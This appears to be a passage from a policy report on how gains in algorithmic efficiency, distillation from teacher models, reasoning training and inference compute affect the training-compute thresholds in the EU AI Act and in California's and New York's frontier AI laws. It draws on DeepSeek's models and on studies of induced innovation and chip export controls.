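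Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to trace the sources of efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which they estimated at about 2.1 times a year. They also found that multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested overstates the combined gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times.

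### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates, with the time each implies for a requirement to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

| Source | What it is based on | Yearly gain | From 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (2026) | Small training runs with methods and data from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to larger runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
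| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64, as later updated) | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Test scores | 6 (1–50) | 1.3 years |
| Ho (2026) | Judgement from the literature | 10 (2–50) | 1 year |
| Scher | Judgement from test scores and the literature | 20 (2–200) | 0.8 years |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Test scores also reflect later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. But newer models are more likely to have been tuned for popular tests, which inflates the apparent gain. Many also do more computation when they answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to answering.

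The choice of models also affects the estimates. Scher set out to measure "catch-up", which is how quickly anyone can match an existing model by any means, including learning from its outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to have been trained on a larger model's outputs because they wanted to measure improvements in developers' own training runs. Catch-up is more relevant to a legal threshold, since the worry is that a later developer will reproduce a regulated model's abilities with less compute than the threshold. A commenter on Scher's post thought the method exaggerated progress, but still forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall about thirteenfold within a year.

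Estimates that agree may not support one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the threefold figure for training compute seems to be confirmed by a threefold figure in *The Price of Progress* (2025), but the second figure measures the reduction in compute needed to run trained models.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that algorithmic efficiency across all training improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also directly compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on a widely used test of knowledge, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

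The estimates for recent years are higher than those for earlier ones, but they also count more kinds of improvement, so the difference does not show that research sped up, let alone that the new laws caused it to. The 2012–2023 trend is better evidence of how efficiency improves without a threshold, because nearly all of that period came before the first one.

### What the gains consist of

Ho thinks better training data is much of the explanation for a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, which he notes seems implausible at first. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' designs do not look that different.

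Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the compute saved by better training text with that saved by better model recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 operations. Models trained on the newest text needed 12 times less compute to reach the same test score than those trained on the oldest, and models built with the newest recipe needed 3.7 times less than those built with the oldest. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were filtering text from across the internet with a classifier trained to predict what would improve a model.

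Over the six years, the newest recipe and text together gave a gain of about 15 times, well short of the 44 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Patel and Han also warn that good filtering may help small models most. A large model can absorb more mediocre text without harm, and needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) nonetheless reports signs that changes to architecture and training methods have recently begun to matter more again.

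Architecture is the other large source of efficiency gains. Until 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which read a text one token at a time. The transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once and learns which ones are relevant to each other. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, with a range of 3 to 46.

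A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a transformer's layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router sends each token to only one or a few of them. In the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, N therefore counts only the active parameters, which are those used for a given token.

Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. If it used all 400 billion parameters for each token, the total would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. For the same capability, the reduction is less than tenfold, because a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token is usually weaker than one of the same total size that uses all of them. For example, DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model performed about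 as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 while using 40% of the compute.

Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts designs vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of 7 to 11 in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek-V3 also differed in several other ways, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to its mixture-of-experts design.

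Developers have also learned to balance model size and data. The Kaplan scaling laws of 2020 led them to put most additional compute into more parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this correction alone reduces the compute needed at the scale of leading models by a factor of 2 to 4. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that better optimizers, the procedures that set how far to adjust each parameter at each training step, reduced it by less than a factor of 2.

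Some improvements save time or money without reducing training compute, which the laws count in operations. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges a transformer's calculations so that the chip spends less time moving data to and from memory. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger test model, it cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes but left the number of operations about the same, so it would not help a developer get under a compute threshold.

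### Improvements that help only at scale

A scale-independent improvement saves the same fraction of compute in training runs of any size, while the saving from a scale-dependent improvement changes with the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. Someone who tested it only on small models would badly underestimate how much compute it saves in large runs.

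Sanderson and colleagues looked for both kinds in small versions of GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one or more improvements at a time.

| Improvement | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
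| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A figure below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. The last two changes did this in the small model but had almost no effect in the larger one, which fits the idea that they need a larger model to help. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from the other rows that a developer with little compute can still make progress. Those changes did improve efficiency, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The two models are too close in size to show whether the gain would keep shrinking, and both are tiny by current standards.

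Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. They trained both architectures at a range of sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes a larger run. Extrapolating the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

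They then added the other known improvements. Better balancing of parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and improvements that work equally well at all sizes contributed 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400. Counted in doublings, 88% of the gain depends on scale. For small models, they put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at less than a factor of 100.

On this account, much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the part that doesn't depend on scale is only about 9% a year. If nothing else improved, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 26 years to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

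That is probably far too pessimistic. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating a curve across five orders of magnitude, as Ho points out. The largest gains are also measured against the LSTM, which leading developers no longer use. The study did not test data quality experimentally and left out the later stages of training. Ho adds that capabilities kept improving in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

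### What this means for a developer who stays small

A model trained just under a legal threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations still uses at least a million times as much compute as these experiments. At that scale, its developer can already benefit from transformers, mixtures of experts and the Chinchilla balance. The developer would miss later inventions that help only in larger runs, and its models would improve more slowly than the historical figures suggest if much of the past progress came from growing compute.

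The formula for effective compute also shows how far behind the leaders it would fall. Suppose a developer stays at 10^26 operations from the moment the leaders pass that point, everyone uses equally good methods, and the leaders raise their training compute by 4.1 times a year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. After t years, the smaller developer matches what the leaders could do this many years earlier:

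lag = t × ln(4.1) / (ln(4.1) + ln(g))

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer that stays below the threshold has models 1.7 years behind the frontier after three years. If it grows tenfold each year, the lag is 1.1 years. Efficiency gains let the developer reproduce older frontier models, but its distance from the newest ones keeps growing. For an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as giving expert help with a weapon, the lag only delays when the developer's models acquire it. The delay would be longer if efficiency methods depended on scale, and shorter if the developer could learn from the leaders' models.

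Past methods may also be a poor guide to what a developer could find with limited compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that existing methods may favour large runs because developers have been increasing compute and looking for methods that exploit it. A developer with a fixed amount of compute might look for different methods, but nobody has yet shown how much it would find.

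Josephson (2025) worked on the small GPT-2 experiments and concludes from them, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that algorithmic gains available at any scale make a threshold harder to choose. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a threshold would have to come down once developers can train dangerous models below it.

### AI systems that speed up the research

AI systems may raise g by doing some of the research themselves. In July 2026, the evaluation group METR examined this in *Expenditure horizon*, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. It put the cost of each further 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs, METR spent more than $10,000 on AI agents attempting the same task and estimated their "expenditure horizons", its measure of how far such agents can advance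 the work, at between zero and $3,000.

The contest is a useful test for compute thresholds because nearly all of its speed-ups reduce the number of operations. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to other improvements from 2024 to 2026. But the contest uses a very small model that people have already optimised heavily, so agents might find gains more easily elsewhere. METR says that many credible claims exist that AI has begun to accelerate algorithmic progress, and that the size of the effect is hard to determine.

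Data from inside a leading company suggest that software work has sped up somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. These figures measure programming output, and a company could write much more code without making its training runs proportionally more efficient.

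Data work may be the easiest part to automate. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said many past improvements in training text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections and keeping what works. These trials would require compute, as Barnett (2025) notes of algorithmic research generally in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Ho expects that need to hold progress back, but still gives about a 15% chance that full automation would raise efficiency 100,000-fold in one year. A capability that had taken 10^26 operations would then take 10^21, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

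## Distillation, reasoning training and other compute that a threshold may not count

A developer that stays below a threshold falls behind the leaders more slowly if it can learn from their models. It may then seem to have found a more efficient way to train, even though much of the computation took place in another company's data centre. The efficiency gain is real if the total computation used to get the result, by the developer and everyone else, has fallen. If only the developer's own training run has become smaller, the computation has moved somewhere the law may not count it.

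In a 2025 critique written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argued that such shifts are making compute a worse guide to capability. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so counting pre-training alone captured almost all of it. Legislators can account for better algorithms by updating the threshold periodically, but Epoch AI doubts that this is enough when developers also change what they use compute for, because how much capability each use adds is not well understood.

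### What the laws count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a developer should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, apart from some listed exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

California's definition, in the text reproduced by AGORA, covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The final New York act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words.

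| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model itself, including later stages | Counted | Counted |
| Using a larger model to write training text for it | Counted, unless the text is public | Not mentioned |
| Training that larger model | Need not be counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers during training | Need not be counted | Not mentioned |
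| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not counted |

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the classic version the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Ordinary text contains much less information, because it shows only the word the writer chose. A teacher might give "car" a probability of 60%, "truck" 30% and "bus" 5%, which also tells the student that these words fit in similar places. The student's error on one token is

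loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. In ordinary training, p is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all the others.

A developer who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on text the teacher generates. Epoch AI calls this synthetic data and uses "distillation" only for the classic version, but many developers call both methods distillation.

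Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small version of Google's early language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold efficiency gain. But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT first, so the two models together took at least 103% of BERT's compute. Anyone who later distils another small model from BERT can skip the first 100%. Distillation therefore saves later developers a great deal of compute, but it saves none for the first developer to reach a new ability.

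Even without any law, developers have a good reason to distil, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the two smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. The spread of distillation is therefore weak evidence that thresholds have changed what companies build.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, describes in detail how the company made the smaller models.

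The researchers had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions, partly from the training data of the earlier model DeepSeek-V3. The combined examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on two or three passes through the examples. They did not use reinforcement learning on these six models.

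The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. For the last column, each model answered every contest problem 64 times, and only its most common answer counted.

| Model | AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AIME 2024, best of 64 by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | – |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 86.7 |
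| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 26.7 |

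The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of R1's score in mathematics and 87% in science and programming. The smallest student solved three times as many contest problems as GPT-4o, then one of the best-known large models, but did clearly worse than GPT-4o in science and programming. The training examples may explain part of this, since three-quarters were about mathematics or programming and only about 1% were about science and engineering. The students also wrote long solutions before answering, unlike GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they used more computation on each question.

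Distilling the 70-billion-parameter student took about 5 × 10^21 operations by the usual formula, roughly 1/2,000 of the EU threshold. That would cost about $4,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. It was cheap because DeepSeek had already trained the teacher and Meta had already trained the student on general language.

To test whether the teacher was necessary, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That version solved 47% of the contest problems, against 72.6% for the distilled version, and scored lower on the other tests too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, an August 2026 survey, still uses the R1 students as an example of this difference. But none of the students outscored R1 when each model gave a single answer. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going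 beyond what existing models can do may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

R1, the teacher in the experiment, was itself below the EU threshold, so the experiment does not show distillation transferring abilities from a model above a legal threshold to one below it. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the further training that turned it into R1 added little. The scores also date from early 2025, so they do not show how much of a current frontier model's ability a student could keep.

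### Counting a teacher and its student

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then a student model with 4 × 10^24. If the law counts the two separately, the teacher is above both the EU and the American thresholds. The student is below both, at 40% of the EU figure and 4% of the American one. If the law adds the teacher's training to the student's, the student is also above both thresholds, with a total of 3.04 × 10^26 operations, of which its own training run makes up 1.3%.

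The EU guidelines give a figure between these two. They leave out the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute the teacher uses to write private training text. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, since the model only makes the prediction. A teacher with a trillion active parameters would use 2 × 10^12 operations per token, or 2 × 10^24 for a trillion tokens.

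The guidelines also count the compute used to generate text that the developer throws away. In their example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the developer in this example kept only a fifth of the text, it would have to generate five trillion tokens to get one trillion, which would take 10^25 operations.

| What the count adds to the student's own 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Total | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
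|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Writing a trillion tokens and keeping them all | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Writing five trillion tokens and keeping one trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Training the teacher, but not writing the text | 3.04 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A count that includes the teacher's training compute would catch students that have inherited a dangerous ability, but also many that have not. All six R1 students had the same teacher, so the count would have added the same large amount to each of their totals, even though the smallest solved only about half as many science problems as the largest. The count would also add as much for a teacher that supplied a few thousand examples as for one that wrote all of a student's training text.

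It can be unclear whether a model had a teacher. DeepSeek trained V3 on web pages and electronic books, and found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, although DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include their text. The Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic text because a developer may not be able to tell that text from other public text.

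### New York's distillation clause

An earlier print of New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, however little compute its training took. It defines knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The larger model had to be above the compute threshold, so the clause did not cover models distilled from a distilled model that was below it.

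The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was narrower. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it covered a distilled model only if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The student model in the example would have cost about $2.8 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so the clause would not have covered it, though it would have at twice those prices.

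Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause, along with the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. The test of 10^26 operations remains.

### Who answers for the teacher

Distillation requires a teacher model, and a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is normally subject to the law. Its developer has to assess the risks of the abilities a student model might later copy, or at least publish information about them. This weakens the argument that thresholds will fill the market with dangerous small models, because distillation cannot bring a new frontier ability below the threshold until somebody has trained a larger model that has it.

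The duties do not automatically extend to the student, though. A second company that distils a student with 4 × 10^24 operations does not become a frontier developer under California's act. If the teacher's developer makes the student, it remains a frontier developer but does not appear to owe a separate transparency report for the student.

European law is less clear when the same company makes both models. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model, and mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for distilled versions too. That reading is hard to reconcile with the explicit exception for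 the compute used to train a teacher. The two passages are most consistent if a student with its own large pre-training run counts as a new model, while a slimmed-down copy of the teacher counts as the same model as the teacher. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

Some teachers may also be outside the law's reach. The EU's act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. If a foreign company sells only the student there, the guidelines do not add the teacher's training to the student's count. New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's names no territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws do not apply elsewhere. In such cases the student may be the only one of the two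 models that a regulator can examine, and its own compute gives little warning of what it learned from the teacher. (The EU Commission could still designate it on the basis of its capabilities.)

### Synthetic data in the main training run

The R1 students learned from their teacher's text after their main training, but developers can also include such text in the main training itself. Microsoft did this with its small model phi-4, using GPT-4o to write much of the material. Epoch AI estimates that generating it took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

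Part of the benefit is an efficiency gain from better training text. Even if generating the text adds a quarter to the training compute, a developer may still need less compute in total to reach the same capability. The rest of the benefit depends on the larger model that wrote the text, which took far more compute to train than the text took to generate.

President Biden's executive order did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to Epoch AI, while the EU's act does. California's and New York's acts count computing "for the original training run", and a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that includes generating synthetic data.

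Newer ways of using models to prepare data are harder to classify. Developers use models to rate and filter web pages, or to write out each step of a simple mathematics problem. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. The EU's general rule seems to include much of this work, since it contributes to capability. But the guidelines exempt work that helps only through what people learn from it, such as a failed experiment with synthetic data whose results the developer discards.

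Synthetic data works best where a developer can check it. DeepSeek's researchers could discard wrong solutions in mathematics and programming by comparing them with known answers or running the code. For more general examples, they relied on people to check the outputs. They also warn that narrow or biased examples can make a model worse at handling new situations. R1's training set consists mostly of single exchanges, which they say may have limited the model's ability to hold longer conversations.

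### Reasoning training

The laws do count reinforcement learning done after the main training run, but it can still weaken a threshold if each operation adds much more capability than a pre-training operation.

DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, shows how the method works. The researchers gave the base model problems with known answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program rewarded those that reached the right answer in the right format. The training then made solutions like the better ones more likely and the others less likely, according to

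A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward for one solution and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 point, and the others earn 0, each right solution gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, none of them stands out and the problem teaches the model nothing.

R1-Zero gained a great deal from a fairly small addition of compute. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, its score on the AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this training took 101,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the 2.8 million used for the base model. Epoch AI's estimate was higher, at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

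Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's o1. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, and that the same amount of additional pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not confirmed the base model or the amount of compute. o1 also spent longer on each question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra training.

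Reasoning training is largely a true efficiency gain, even when all the compute is added up, because it needs no larger teacher model. The law also counts nearly all of the compute it uses. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train, plus 10% for reasoning training, totals 9.9 × 10^25 and stays below the American threshold. That count is correct, but a 2023 model with the same total would have been far less capable.

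This advantage may shrink as developers use more reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to the same amount in roughly four to seven months. After that, it could grow no faster than a developer's total supply of chips. In the example, reasoning training at 20% of pre-training compute would already take the model's counted compute over the threshold, to 1.08 × 10^26. The EU guidelines expect developers who start below the EU threshold to keep tracking their compute, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they cross it or learn that they will.

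DeepSeek first tried reasoning training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME mathematics contest. The models began to repeat themselves as their solutions got longer. Alibaba's Qwen2-Math, a somewhat later model with 7 billion parameters, improved to 22.3%, well below the score of the distilled model of that size. Reasoning training also depends on a reliable way to grade answers. DeepSeek could build one for mathematics but not for writing, and did little of this training on software engineering because each test took too long.

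When a simple program can't grade a model's answers, developers often train a reward model to do it. Epoch AI objects that thresholds ignore the compute this takes, and reports that OpenAI researchers credited a general-purpose grading model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. Even if every answer had reached the 8,192-token limit, this would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for its grader.

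### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. On a set of 2024 mathematics contest problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used more tokens on harder problems, from under 100 for a question like 1 + 1 to more than 18,000 for the hardest.

At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, R1 used about 6.5 × 10^14 operations on an average problem. It would have to solve five billion such problems to use as much compute as its base model's training. Extra inference for a single user therefore takes very little compute compared with training, but a company's total across millions of users can exceed the training compute.

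Extra inference can make up for some of what a small model lacks. The 7-billion-parameter R1 student solved 55.5% of the AIME problems with one attempt each, and 83.3% when its answer was the most common one from 64 attempts. The second score is slightly higher than R1's with one attempt. If both models write solutions of similar length, the student's 64 attempts took about 12 times as much compute per problem as R1's single attempt. This extra compute is used after training, so the student's training count is the same whether it makes one attempt or 64.

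Voting works only when a question has a short answer that different attempts can agree on, and when the model gets it right often enough. GPT-4o improved only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts, because it repeated its mistakes. A model usually has to learn to reason at length before more time helps it much.

Tools also improve models without any more training compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code made an existing model much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

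None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer users' questions, and a developer could hardly include it, since the total is unknown until people have used the model. Oddly, the EU's rule counts the operations a model uses to write a solution toward the next model's threshold if the developer puts the solution into a private training set, but not if the model writes the same solution for a customer.

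## Whether scarce or capped compute speeds up efficiency research

Under a compute threshold, a developer can still train a larger model if it accepts the legal duties. A chip shortage or a legal cap removes that option, so any push toward efficiency research should be stronger than under a threshold. The evidence on scarcity therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much a threshold could speed up that research.

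### How inventors responded to expensive energy

Economists use the term induced innovation for research that a price or rule redirects. The idea goes back to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists had little data to test this until patent records became available on computer. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how energy prices affect inventions that save energy or supply it in new ways.

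Popp measured each field's patent applications as a share of all American applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices. His later summary, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 technologies. This means a lasting 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy's share of patents by about 3.5%, with more than half of the increase in the first five years. Some fields responded much faster. Solar energy patent applications, for example, rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

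Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices rose until 1981. Inventors were less likely to cite newer energy patents than older ones, which suggests that the most useful ideas came first. In an early draft of the study, Popp (1999) suspected that inventors had taken some of the early inventions "off the shelf", because they already knew how to build them and high prices made them worth selling. In the 13 industries that Popp examined, new inventions accounted for only about a third of the change in energy use after a price change. The rest came from companies switching to other inputs.

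Nobody has measured such an elasticity for AI, but Popp's suggests how large the effect could be. If a shortage doubled what developers pay for compute, they would do about 28% more efficiency research at an elasticity of 0.354 (2^0.354 ≈ 1.28). If progress rose in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would become a fourfold one (3^1.28 ≈ 4.1). The additional research would take a little over two years to make up for a halving of compute, and longer if developers responded as slowly as energy inventors did. A threshold has a far weaker effect. A duty that costs $1 million raises the reward for halving a $140 million training run by about 1.4%, which would add roughly 0.5% to efficiency research at the same elasticity.

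The comparison with energy probably overstates how much scarcity helps, because an inventor can design a better furnace without using much oil, while AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. A shortage of compute gives researchers more reason to look for efficient methods, but it also limits the experiments they can run to find them.

The way a rule is written also affects what inventors improve. Before 1990, most new American coal-fired power stations had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulfur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur. A 1990 law then set up tradable pollution permits and let each company choose how to cut its emissions. Popp found fewer scrubber inventions after that, but the new ones removed more sulfur. In the same way, a chip shortage rewards anything that gets more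 out of a chip, including ways to do each operation faster, whereas a legal threshold measured in FLOP rewards only methods that need fewer operations.

### Chips built to fit the export rules

US export controls on China are the closest thing to a natural experiment with scarce compute. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia has redesigned its chips to comply. Its H800 calculated about as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at the calculations used in training but worked well for answering users' questions.

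According to the National Law Review, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the H20 in April 2025, reversed itself that July, and in January 2026 agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case. Because developers faced changing limits, the effect of the controls is harder to measure.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours for each stage of training and calculates their cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

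| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek's total for V3 covers the final training run and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Even so, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) said it challenged common assumptions about what an advanced model requires. The total is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this size and design, 10% less than DeepSeek reported, and concludes that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws.

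DeepSeek's engineers saved resources on V3 in several ways. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and let the chip work faster. They were the first to show that this works at such a scale. They arranged the training so that chips exchanged data while still calculating, which partly made up for the H800's slow connections. They also used a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, mainly to make the finished model cheaper to run.

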